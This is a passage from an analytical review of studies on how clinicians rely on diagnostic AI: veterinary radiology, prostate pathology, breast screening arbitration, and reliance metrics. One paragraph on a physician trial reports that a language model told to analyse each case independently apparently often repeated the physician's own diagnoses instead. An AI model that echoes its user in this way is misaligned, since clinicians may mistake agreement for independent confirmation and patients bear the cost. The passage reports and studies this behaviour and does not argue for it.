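If one-step readers were less sure of findings that the AI had not flagged, they should also have given those findings lower likelihoods. Among the unflagged findings that readers called present, the average likelihood was 75% in the one-step group and 77% in the two-step group. Among the flagged ones, it was 89% and 90%.

Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the likelihoods did not vary between workflows, but the data can't establish that either. For unflagged findings, the standard errors are 2 and 3 points, so the one-step group's true average could plausibly be from 9 points lower to 5 points higher than the two-step group's. The likelihoods are therefore compatible with a modest difference in confidence, and since the requests are compatible with no difference, chance is enough to explain why only one measure suggests one.

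Even if the gap in requests is real, the measures may not conflict. Suppose that readers ask for a second opinion whenever the likelihood they assign to a finding is below some threshold, and that these likelihoods are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Each percentage point then contains 2% of the findings. If every likelihood falls by 2 points, another 4% of findings drop below the threshold, and the second-opinion rate rises from 6% to 10%. A fall in average likelihood too small to notice could produce nearly all the observed gap in requests.

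The averages may also hide a difference because the AI affected which findings went into them. One-step readers called 7% of unflagged findings present and two-step readers 8%. For example, one-step readers might have called 80 of every 1,000 unflagged findings present without the AI, but dropped the 10 weakest, which they rated at 50%, because the AI hadn't flagged them. Dropping those 10 would raise the average from 77% to 81%, so the observed 75% would hide a fall of 6 points. But the difference between 7% and 8% could easily be chance, so there may be no hidden fall.

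The slider also appears to have been insensitive. If the AI's scores influenced one-step readers, their likelihoods should have been closer to those scores than two-step readers' likelihoods were. For unflagged findings that readers called present, the average distance from the AI's score was 33 points for one-step readers and 35 for two-step readers. For flagged findings, the distances were 15 and 16. Yet the jump at 60% shows that the AI's output did influence the one-step group's calls. Since the slider barely registered that influence, it could easily have missed a change in confidence too.

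Two-step readers may also have given most of their answers before the AI could influence them. The slider, the call and the second-opinion box were on the same screen, and readers often spent little time on the AI's output after revealing it. If they left the box unchanged, their 6% request rate reflects doubts they had before knowing that the AI disagreed, while the one-step group's 11% reflects doubts after knowing. This could explain the gap in requests, but not why the likelihoods were the same, since two-step readers could have left the slider unchanged as well.

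The gap in requests may not be real. If it is, and there was no such gap in likelihoods, the explanation that best fits the averages is that readers had a reason to ask other than being less sure of the finding. A radiologist who sees a fracture that the AI has not flagged may be just as sure of it and still want a colleague to settle the disagreement. She has more reason to ask when a mistake would be serious, and the gap was largest for critical findings. When the AI agrees with her, she may feel that it has already done the colleague's job. One participant wrote that the AI could help when "on the fence about a finding instead of asking a colleague their opinion".

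Fogliato and colleagues also asked readers about confidence directly, in a final questionnaire. Asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the AI had increased their confidence, one-step readers averaged 4.3 and two-step readers 3.0. The difference is right at the 10% limit. So the group that asked for more second opinions on unflagged findings, which would suggest lower confidence, also gave the AI more credit for raising its confidence. Both could be true, because readers agreed with the AI on about nine findings in ten. An overall impression would mostly reflect those cases, while the 11% comes entirely from disagreements.

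### One set of requests, two conclusions

Fogliato and colleagues expected the two-step workflow to be slower, but its median time per X-ray was 139 seconds, compared with 152 for the one-step workflow. They suggest that one-step readers may have considered the AI's output more carefully, and cite as support that these readers' requests for second opinions depended more on whether the AI agreed with them. Later, when discussing the likelihoods, they interpret the same requests as a sign that one-step readers were less confident when the AI had not flagged their finding, and perhaps more confident when it had.

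Both interpretations can apply to the same request, since a reader who takes the AI seriously may lose confidence when it disagrees and ask for help. But a reader can also lose confidence without weighing the AI's output, or weigh it carefully and stay confident. One reader might notice that there is no triangle, feel uneasy and tick the box without looking at the X-ray again. Another might go back to the X-ray, work out why the AI probably missed the fracture, and leave the box empty. Researchers who took requests as a sign of careful thought would misjudge both readers.

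Other results from the experiment count against the idea that one-step readers weighed the AI's advice more carefully. They agreed with the AI slightly more often than two-step readers whether its advice was good or bad, whereas more careful readers should be better at telling the two apart. They also responded more strongly to the triangle, which added no information to the score beside it. One-step readers found the AI useful for 36% of images, compared with 17% for two-step readers, but people can find advice useful without examining it closely, and this gap could also be due to chance.

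An increase in requests for second opinions is a point in favour of showing the AI's output from the start if it means that readers are thinking harder about disagreements, but a point against it if they are losing confidence in correct findings. To tell which, a researcher would have to check whether the findings that prompted requests were really present. A request about an absent finding could prevent a false alarm, while a request about one that is present mostly takes up a colleague's time. The published second-opinion rates do not separate these two kinds of request.

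### What the design leaves open

Every reader saw the AI's output for every image, so the experiment can compare early advice with late advice but can't show whether having the AI raised or lowered confidence. The two-step group's first answers come close to an unaided reading, although after a few images those readers had some idea of how the AI behaved. Comparing each reader's ticks and sliders before and after she clicked the button would have been a much better test than comparing 11 people with 8 others. Fogliato and colleagues report the before-and-after comparison only for the calls.

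The requests were hypothetical, and they may also partly reflect how little information the readers had. In practice, a radiologist usually has several views and the animal's history, and might check those before asking a colleague. These readers had only one image, so a reader who requested a second opinion might have wanted another view of the dog, doubting the image more than her own judgement.

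The second-opinion box defaulted to "no", so it had the same weakness as the slider. Each reader had 1,320 of these boxes, and the default could distort the comparison between groups if one workflow led readers to consider more of them.

Readers who never asked for a second opinion pose a different problem, because their request rate was zero throughout even though their confidence must have varied over 40 difficult X-rays. The rate therefore can't be used to tell when they felt sure. Researchers would need more readers, or a question that everyone answers, such as how much they would want a colleague's opinion, rated from 0 to 10. More images from the same readers wouldn't help.

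### What later trials measured instead

More recent trials that varied the order have mostly measured performance. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the order with 70 US physicians and a version of the language model GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. They first released the results in June 2025. Eric Horvitz worked on both this trial and the veterinary one.

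The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could use the AI from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then gave the AI their answers and could revise them. The AI compared its analysis with theirs and criticised both.

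Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave the AI-first group an average of 85%. They gave the AI-second group 82%, up from 75% for its initial answers. The 3-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

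The physicians in the AI-second group seem to have been much more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists were. The physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The radiologists changed 70 of 10,560 calls, but this exaggerates the difference because each X-ray required 33 calls. Eight radiologists read 40 X-rays each, so they changed a call in at most 70 of 320 readings, or 22%. The physicians also had to state whether they were keeping or revising their answers, and the AI gave them reasons instead of the score and triangle the radiologists saw.

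Everett and colleagues measured confidence only by asking participants, at the end of the session, whether the AI's recommendations had increased it. In the AI-first group 96% agreed, and in the AI-second group 97%. Because nearly everyone agreed, the question could hardly reveal a difference between the workflows. It also can't show on which cases confidence rose or whether it should have. The researchers did not report likelihood estimates or requests for a colleague's opinion, and the "second opinion" in their trial is the AI's.

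They also found a problem that could not have arisen in the veterinary experiment, where the AI scored only the image and so could not be influenced by the reader's answer. In the AI-second workflow, the language model received the physician's answers, and although it was instructed to analyse the case independently first, it apparently did not always do so. In a sample of 29 cases per workflow, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them. When it had not, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. A physician who becomes more confident because this AI agrees with her may be mistaking a repetition of her own answer for independent support.

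In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics rated their trust in an AI from 1 to 7. The average was nearly the same for the nine who worked with the AI first (5.19) and the seven who worked without it first (5.18). The two groups appear to have differed in the order of whole blocks of cases rather than the order of steps within each case, so the result doesn't show how a one-step or two-step workflow affects trust. Clinicians were more confident with the AI than without it, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

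A more direct approach is to deliberately give readers wrong advice and count how often they follow it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category. When readers saw the AI's advice first, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it after giving their own answer, they abandoned a correct answer for the altered one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The first figure may include mistakes that readers would have made without the AI, whereas the second counts only changed answers.

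Recording an answer first therefore seems to have protected these radiologists far less than one would expect from the veterinary results. They may have shifted their answers by one category so readily because that is a smaller change than going from "absent" to "present".

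## Second opinions in AI-assisted pathology and breast screening

*Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies* (Eloy, Marques and colleagues, 2023) compared requests for second opinions with and without AI, a comparison the veterinary experiment could not make. Four general pathologists in Portugal examined 105 digital slides of prostate tissue from 41 men. At least two weeks later, they examined the same slides with Paige Prostate, software that marks areas suspicious for cancer, then grades and measures the cancer.

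The slides were probably harder than usual, because the laboratory had used extra staining with antibodies that help to tell cancer from harmless glands when it first reported them. The pathologists could look at the stained slide only if they would have requested it in their ordinary work. If they wanted a second opinion, they could open the original report. This is closer to a real consultation than ticking a box, because they got an answer, although they didn't have to interrupt anyone.

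| 420 readings in each column | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a second opinion | 51 (12.1%) | 31 (7.4%) |
| Requests for extra staining | 193 (46.0%) | 153 (36.4%) |
| Diagnoses of "suspicious, but not conclusive" | 34 (8.1%) | 23 (5.5%) |
| Errors about whether there was cancer | 21 (5.0%) | 26 (6.2%) |
| Median time per slide | 139 seconds | 108.5 seconds |

The falls in both kinds of request were statistically significant, though the change in accuracy was not. Eloy and colleagues conclude that the software reduces the need for second opinions. But they don't report each pathologist's requests separately, so one of the four could account for most of the fall.

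### Four explanations for the fall

The AI may have made the pathologists surer of their diagnoses, with or without good reason. They may instead have been no surer than before, but felt that the AI had already provided a second opinion. They may also have remembered the slides from an earlier reading.

These explanations make different predictions about the readings in which a pathologist asked for a second opinion without the AI but not with it.

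| Explanation | Confidence | Accuracy before any second opinion | Requests if pathologists reread the slides without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified confidence | Rises | Rises to match | No fall |
| Unjustified confidence | Rises | Rises less, or not at all | No fall |
| AI in place of the colleague | Need not change | Need not change | No fall |
| Familiarity with the slides | Rises | May rise | Fall |

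Eloy and colleagues did not record the pathologists' confidence or what each would have diagnosed before opening the report, and nobody read the slides twice without the AI. But some of their other results are relevant to the question.

The AI does not seem to have made the pathologists more accurate. All their errors were on 13 slides, for which Eloy and colleagues list every diagnosis. With the AI, each pathologist repeated every error they had made without it, 21 in all, and there were five new errors. If changes were equally likely to be for better or worse, all five changes would go the same way about 6% of the time. The new errors were on only three slides, so they are weak evidence that the AI did harm.

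Requesting fewer second opinions with AI could have been reasonable if the pathologists had been requesting too many without it. At least 30 of the 51 requests made without AI ended in a correct diagnosis, since there were only 21 errors. But some of those diagnoses may have been correct because the pathologist had just read the original report.

The reference standard is also a weak check on confidence. Where all four pathologists agreed, Eloy and colleagues treated their diagnosis as correct, so an error that all four made would go undetected. Two other pathologists, who could see the stained slides and the AI's output, decided the 13 disputed slides. For ten of these, the question was whether a tiny patch was a small cancer or merely suspicious.

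One of those patches measured 0.7 mm. The reference diagnosis was "suspicious", and two pathologists called it suspicious without the AI but cancer with it. That looks like unjustified confidence, though it is only one slide. One of the two agreed fully with the software less often than any other pathologist, and Eloy and colleagues describe this pathologist as clearly lacking confidence in it.

Requests for second opinions fell by about the same proportion for benign slides (from 22 to 13, or 41%) and cancers (from 29 to 18, or 38%), although pathologists recorded full agreement with the software in 89% of benign readings and 32% of cancer readings. If pathologists had made fewer requests because the AI agreed with them, requests should have fallen more for benign slides.

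Full agreement was a very demanding standard for cancers, so this result is weaker evidence against reassurance than it seems. The software also measured the tumour, and pathologists could not edit its measurement, which Eloy and colleagues give as the main reason for the low agreement. A pathologist could therefore be reassured that the AI had also found cancer but still record a disagreement over the measurement. For the same reason, full agreement is a poor measure of trust. A better test would use agreement on whether there was cancer, and note whether each request for a second opinion concerned the diagnosis, the grade or something else.

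Familiarity with the cases is hard to rule out, because the unaided reading always came first and the gap could be as short as two weeks, half of what the FDA recommends. In 51 of the unaided readings, the pathologists wanted a second opinion and could read the original report, so anyone who still remembered the report had little reason to ask again. They gave the same answer about whether there was cancer both times in 415 of 420 readings. The change of viewer probably had the opposite effect to familiarity, since the pathologists used the old one every day. If half of them had used the AI first, Eloy and colleagues could have separated its effect from that of a second look.

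### The same software in routine work

Two later studies tested Paige Prostate on new patients, so pathologists could not remember the slides. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, describe the CONFIDENT P trial, which allocated 82 patients to reading with or without the AI. Relative to the number of cancers found, the risk of extra staining with the AI was 0.55 times as high as without it per patient and 0.41 times as high per slide.

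Pathologists in the group without AI received stained slides for every case, so the trial can't show how often they would have requested staining if they had been free to choose. Those in the AI group requested staining as needed, but the protocol required it for every slide that looked negative. These figures therefore don't measure a change in what pathologists asked for. The trial's abstract doesn't report the number of second opinions.

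The trial did measure confidence, and pathologists were confident or highly confident in 80% of their diagnoses with the AI and 56% without it. Familiarity can't explain that difference. The result makes it more plausible that the Portuguese pathologists also became surer of their diagnoses, but not that their added confidence was justified. The AI did not save time in the trial. The median time per slide was 139 seconds with it and 112 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the time saved in the Portuguese experiment may therefore have come from the pathologists seeing the slides again, although the two workflows differed in other ways.

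*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes Articulate Pro, a study of 1,613 cases at three English hospitals. Specialist pathologists first worked without AI, and in the last phase could consult it whenever they liked. The share of cases with extra staining fell from 39% to 24% at one hospital, from 26% to 14% at another, and from 40% to 21% at the third. After adjustment for the mix of diagnoses, the odds of extra staining fell by at least half at every hospital (odds ratios 0.50, 0.43 and 0.33). Because the study compared earlier patients with later ones, other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. At the hospital with the largest fall, some of the pathologists had also changed.

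Browning and colleagues could analyse second opinions at only one of the three hospitals, because another did not routinely record them and the third had a second pathologist review every case. At least one further pathologist gave an opinion in 25 of 303 cases before the AI (8.3%) and 19 of 336 with it (5.7%). The odds ratio was 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 1.26, so the result is compatible with a large fall, no change or a small rise. The observed proportional fall of 31% is not far from the 39% in the Portuguese experiment. Unlike nearly all the requests described so far, these were actual consultations about real patients.

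One case suggests how AI can replace a check that a pathologist would otherwise have requested. In an intermediate phase, pathologists had to record their own report before seeing the AI's output. One noticed a tiny patch, thought it was probably benign, and considered requesting extra staining, but recorded a benign diagnosis knowing that the AI's output would follow. The AI then marked the patch, and after further checks the final diagnosis was a low-grade cancer. The first report therefore did not show what the pathologist would have done without AI, even though the AI's output was still hidden. A reader who knows that an AI will check the case might also put off asking a colleague for a second opinion.

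The pathologists don't seem to have noticed that they were making fewer requests for staining. Requests had fallen at every hospital, but only one of the eight pathologists who answered the final survey agreed that AI might reduce them.

All eight pathologists were also confident that a case would usually prove benign if the AI marked nothing suspicious. This was reasonable for most cases, but less so when pathologists had to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. In that phase, the AI marked nothing in 54 cases, and the final diagnosis was suspicious in nine of them and cancer in two. In the last phase, when pathologists could see the output throughout, the final diagnosis was suspicious in only 6 of 120 such cases. Browning and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have looked harder when they knew the AI would check them. But both phases used the final report as the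 standard, so a suspicious patch counted as benign if the AI and the pathologist both missed it. The better result in the last phase may therefore be partly due to pathologists accepting the AI's negative outputs.

Articulate Pro has co-authors employed by Paige, the company that makes the software. Paige helped design the study and prepare the manuscript but took no part in analysing the data. Eloy and colleagues all give Portuguese hospitals and research institutes as their affiliations.

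### Second opinions by rule

In the intermediate phase of Articulate Pro, the protocol required staining or another pathologist's opinion whenever the AI and the pathologist disagreed about whether a case was suspicious, or differed about the grade in a way likely to affect treatment. This applied to 142 of 386 cases (37%). Pathologists chose to check only another 16. At the hospital where 8% of cases had received a further opinion before the AI was introduced, the protocol now required staining or another opinion for 36%. It required these checks whatever the pathologist thought of the AI, so the higher figure does not mean that pathologists had become four times as doubtful.

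Breast screening programmes with two readers have used arbitration since long before AI. If the readers disagree about whether to recall a woman for tests, a further reader or a panel decides. If an AI replaces one of the readers, its disagreements with the other go to arbitration too.

The rate of referral to arbitration can change without any change in the human reader. Suppose a radiologist and the AI would each recall 50 of 1,000 women, with 20 women in common. They disagree about 60 women, who all go to arbitration. If the programme lowers the AI's threshold so that it recalls 100 women, 25 of them in common with the radiologist, the number in arbitration rises to 100, even though the radiologist has made the same decisions with the same confidence.

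Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, show how much the rule for sending cases to arbitration affects how many are sent. They replaced the original second reader with an AI from Google on past mammograms of about 45,600 women from two British screening centres. Google employees co-wrote the paper, and a British public research funder paid for the work. At the centre that sent only disagreements to arbitration, the share of women sent rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. At the other, which also sent women whom both readers wanted to recall, it rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. The AI performed similarly at both centres, so its performance explains little of the difference between the increases of 142% and 22%.

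*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a trial called GEMINI, in which human readers first made the usual decision without the AI. If they decided against recall but the AI favoured it, two or three senior colleagues reviewed the case. The number of these reviews can't measure how much the original readers trusted the AI's opinion, because they never saw it.

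### The decision after referral

Arbiters see both opinions before deciding what to do, so their decisions are better evidence of trust. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues examined these decisions for a trial of 54,991 women in Sweden. Two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists decided in a consensus discussion whether to recall the woman.

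| Flagged by | Mammograms flagged | Women recalled | Cancers among women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The AI alone referred almost exactly as many women for discussion as a single radiologist did, but the recalls suggest that radiologists treated the two kinds of flag very differently. The discussion led to recall three times as often when the flag came from a radiologist, yet the recalled women were over six times as likely to have cancer when it came from the AI. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a fourfold difference for invasive cancers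 alone, which were found in 13% of women recalled after an AI flag and 3.07% of those recalled after a single radiologist's flag.

The radiologists could have produced this pattern by applying one standard to every mammogram, so it doesn't necessarily mean that they demanded stronger evidence when only the AI had flagged one. Suppose they recall any woman whose mammogram suggests more than a 2% chance of cancer. Suppose also that 5% of the mammograms flagged by the AI suggest a 20% chance and the rest 0.5%, while 14% of those flagged by a radiologist suggest a 3% chance and the rest 0.5%. The panel would then recall 5% of the women flagged by the AI and find cancer in 20% of those recalled. For women flagged by a radiologist, the figures would be 14% and 3%. These results are close to the real ones.

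Dembrower and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, acknowledge that the AI may respond to signs that radiologists find hard to see, so radiologists could take its flags seriously and still find nothing to justify a recall. Follow-up should help test this, because some of the roughly 1,800 women not recalled after an AI-only flag may later develop symptoms of a cancer that was already there. If such cancers prove more common among them than among women not recalled after a radiologist's flag, the evidence that radiologists mistrusted the AI will be stronger.

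Warren and colleagues, who already had more than three years of follow-up data, asked 22 readers to arbitrate in pairs. The readers overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 incorrect recall recommendations and 93 of its correct ones. Only 13 of those 93 women had cancers that the original screening had caught. In the other 80, the cancer was found between screening rounds or at the next round, so following the AI's recommendation might have found it earlier.

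Not all of these 93 decisions show too little trust in the AI. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked only the wrong places. An arbiter who finds nothing at the marked places has good reason to overrule the AI, even though its recommendation was correct. In another 20, the AI marked both the cancer and healthy tissue, which may have made the correct mark less convincing. When asked afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. That is consistent with how often they overruled it, but it can't explain why they overruled it for some women and followed its advice for others.

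One way to isolate trust is to show readers the same kind of mark and vary only what they know about its source. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* did this with mammograms from 220 women and four radiologists acting as second readers. One of the researchers works for the AI's manufacturer. The first reader's marks came from an AI in a random half of the cases and from another radiologist in the rest. In a separately chosen random half, the second reader knew whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist. All the marks were plain boxes, and the second reader made the final decision.

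Second readers agreed with other radiologists 92.8% of the time and with the AI 80.3% of the time. This gap does not by itself show that they trusted the AI less, because the AI made more mistakes. It cleared 71.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers. When the researchers adjusted for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading. Second readers were therefore better at correcting the AI's errors than those of other radiologists.

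Second readers may have been more sceptical of the AI than of radiologists, or the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. They corrected 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of its false marks on benign masses. If the AI made more obvious errors than radiologists did, second readers would correct it more often even if they did not know who had made the marks.

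Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the first reader's marks and 13.6% when they didn't, a gap that chance would produce about 3% of the time. The researchers attribute this to knowing that the first reader was an AI. But the percentages correspond to 84 and 60 of the 440 cases read under each condition, including those with a human first reader. Knowing that a mark came from a particular colleague may also have prompted corrections. To show that readers treated the AI differently, the researchers would have to report the effect of disclosure separately for AI and human marks.

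They do give separate figures for cancers that second readers dismissed. The AI had correctly marked all 13, and no radiologist had marked any of them. The second readers knew that the marks came from the AI in seven cases but not in the other six. This nearly even split suggests that they were reacting mainly to the marks or the mammograms rather than out of mistrust of the AI, although with so few cases, disclosure could still have had some effect. In some of the 13 cases, the AI had also marked the other breast, where there was no cancer.

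## Testing whether readers rely on the AI appropriately

Suppose two groups of readers each judge 200 cases with an AI that is right in 160 of them. Each case has one finding, which is present or absent, so a reader who rejects a wrong output is right. Both groups agree with the AI in 160 cases, ask for a second opinion in 20, and state an average confidence of 80%. A researcher who didn't know the true diagnoses could not tell the groups apart.

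| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right (160 cases) | 150 | 120 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong (40 cases) | 10 | 40 |
| Correct final calls | 180 (90%) | 120 (60%) |
| Errors | 20 | 80 |
| Errors on which readers asked for a second opinion | 15 | 8 |

Group A uses the AI well, and its readers are right 90% of the time. Group B's readers are right 60% of the time, which is worse than the 68% they would have scored by agreeing with the AI in a random 80% of cases. Average confidence is 80% in both groups, so group A is underconfident by 10 points and group B is overconfident by 20.

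### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The table shows that readers in group B ended up with the AI's wrong answer 40 times, but not whether the AI caused those errors. The readers may have given up correct answers after seeing the AI's output, or they may have already made the same mistakes on their own. To find out, a researcher needs the answers they gave before seeing the output.

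Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that use the first call, and tested how explanations affected them in an experiment with 200 participants:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the reader switches to the AI's correct answer / cases in which she is wrong at first and the AI is right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the reader keeps her correct answer / cases in which she is right at first and the AI is wrong

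The next table gives group A a set of first calls and shows two different histories that would both produce group B's results.

| | Group A | Group B, same mistakes as the AI | Group B, gives way to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first calls | 152 | 120 | 132 |
| Wrong at first, AI right | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 0% | 33% |
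| Right at first, AI wrong | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Kept the correct answer | 30 | – | 0 |
| Relative self-reliance | 94% | Undefined | 0% |
| Correct final calls | 180 | 120 | 120 |

In the middle column, the AI changed nothing, so those readers need better training or an AI that makes different mistakes from theirs. In the last column, the AI led readers to correct 20 wrong calls but also to change 32 correct calls to wrong ones, so they would have done better without it.

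A high score on one of these measures means little without the other. A reader who always adopts the AI's answer has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%, and a reader who never does has the reverse. A reader who switches to the AI's answer in a random 30% of disagreements gets 30% and 70%. The two figures add up to about 100% whenever a reader's switching is unrelated to whether the AI is right. They add up to 169% for group A and 33% for the version of group B that gives way.

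Some researchers report reliance on good and bad advice separately, while others use the sum or ratio of the two, or a two-dimensional measure (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). A combined score can improve just because people follow the AI more often, as long as it is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI that combines several types of data, adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often they followed advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice.

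Both measures leave out cases in which the reader and the AI agree from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which also uses them, excludes these cases because they don't clearly show reliance. That is sensible, but the measures therefore cannot detect a reader who would have rechecked her answer if the AI hadn't agreed with her.

Requiring readers to answer before they see the AI's output creates a more practical problem, because it changes how they respond to that output. The veterinary radiologists rarely changed an answer they had already given. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first decision before showing the advice. The results of those 20 may therefore understate how much people would rely on an AI whose output is on the screen from the start.

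### Eight radiologists and an AI for prostate MRI

Most of those experiments also tested novices, and only two used people with relevant expertise. For *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy to look for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. Biopsies established which patients had it, so it is clearer when the AI was wrong than it was in the veterinary experiment.

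In the first of two experiments, each radiologist read 75 scans. For each scan, they made a call and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's yes-or-no answer, with an outline of any suspicious area, and made a final call. In the second experiment, at least 30 days later, they read 100 scans, 50 of which they had seen before, with the AI's answer on the screen from the start. Before the second experiment, Chen and colleagues showed each radiologist their own accuracy and the AI's in the first, how often they had changed their mind, and how many of those changes were correct. The radiologists had to answer a question about these figures to continue.

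| Accuracy | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 75 scans | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second experiment, 100 scans | – | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| 50 shared scans, first experiment | 62.5% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| 50 shared scans, second experiment | – | 64.7% | 70.0% |

The AI helped the radiologists, but they would have done even better by copying its answers. Feedback and an earlier look at the AI's output did not improve their accuracy on the scans they read twice.

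In the first experiment, the radiologists initially disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 readings and switched to its answer in 37 of them (20%). Chen and colleagues don't report the two relative measures, but their counts are enough to calculate them. The radiologists switched in 29 of the 109 readings in which they were wrong and the AI was right, a relative AI reliance of 27%. They kept their answer in 64 of the 72 readings in which they were right and the AI was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 89%.

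In other words, they accepted 27% of the corrections they should have accepted and 11% of those they should have refused. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but the 27% they rightly accepted and the 89% they rightly refused add up to only 116%, where 100% would mean no such ability. Individual readers also varied widely. One radiologist switched in 6 of 8 disagreements and another in 2 of 22.

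The confidence ratings would have been a poor guide to any of this. On the shared scans, average confidence was 3.34 before the radiologists saw the AI's answer and 3.35 afterwards, although their accuracy improved. In the second experiment, average confidence was 3.43, but their accuracy was not significantly better than without AI. Chen and colleagues count this rise in confidence as significant, but they used a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08 instead of 0.04.

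The radiologists could still have learned something from each other. In the first experiment, a majority vote of all eight, taken after they had seen the AI's output, was right for 73.3% of the scans, better than both the average radiologist with AI and the AI alone. In the second, the vote was right for 75.0%, again better than the average radiologist but not better than the AI. Chen and colleagues did not ask who wanted a second opinion. If these radiologists had stopped consulting colleagues because they already had the AI's output, they would probably have lost some accuracy, although one colleague helps less than a vote of eight.

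### Three views of the same readings

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers judge reliance in three ways. Ten of the 22 experiments took what they call the traditional view, based only on whether the AI and the final decision were right. Ten took the appropriateness view, based on the two relative measures. The other two took the dominance view, based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the person's decision. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes that researchers who take the dominance view measure this influence with odds ratios instead of proportions.

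The table applies the labels that Raees and Papangelis give for each view to the 600 readings in the first prostate experiment.

| First call | AI | Final call | Readings | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 112 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
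| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 80 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 29 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 64 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
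| Right | Right | Wrong | 3 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 304 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional and appropriateness views can lead to opposite conclusions. On the traditional view, these radiologists over-relied on the AI 120 times and under-relied on it 83 times, which suggests that they followed it too readily. But in 112 of the 120 cases, they had made the same mistake before they saw the AI's answer. On the appropriateness view, they wrongly switched to the AI's answer 8 times and wrongly rejected it 80 times, which suggests that the problem was under-reliance, as Chen and colleagues also conclude.

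The traditional view needs no first call, so researchers can use it with a one-step workflow, but they can't conclude from it that the AI caused the errors.

### The case against trust scores

Raees and Papangelis object to trust scores because trust is a broad impression of a system, while appropriate reliance requires telling right advice from wrong in each case. A person may trust an AI greatly because it tends to agree with her, without ever checking whether it is right. They make the same objection to confidence ratings, which eight of the experiments collected, and to simple counts of how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer.

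Trust scores can help predict how often people follow an AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's scores on a scale of trust and willingness to believe an AI with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. But people can follow an AI more often without following it more selectively, so the correlation is not evidence that the scores predict appropriate reliance.

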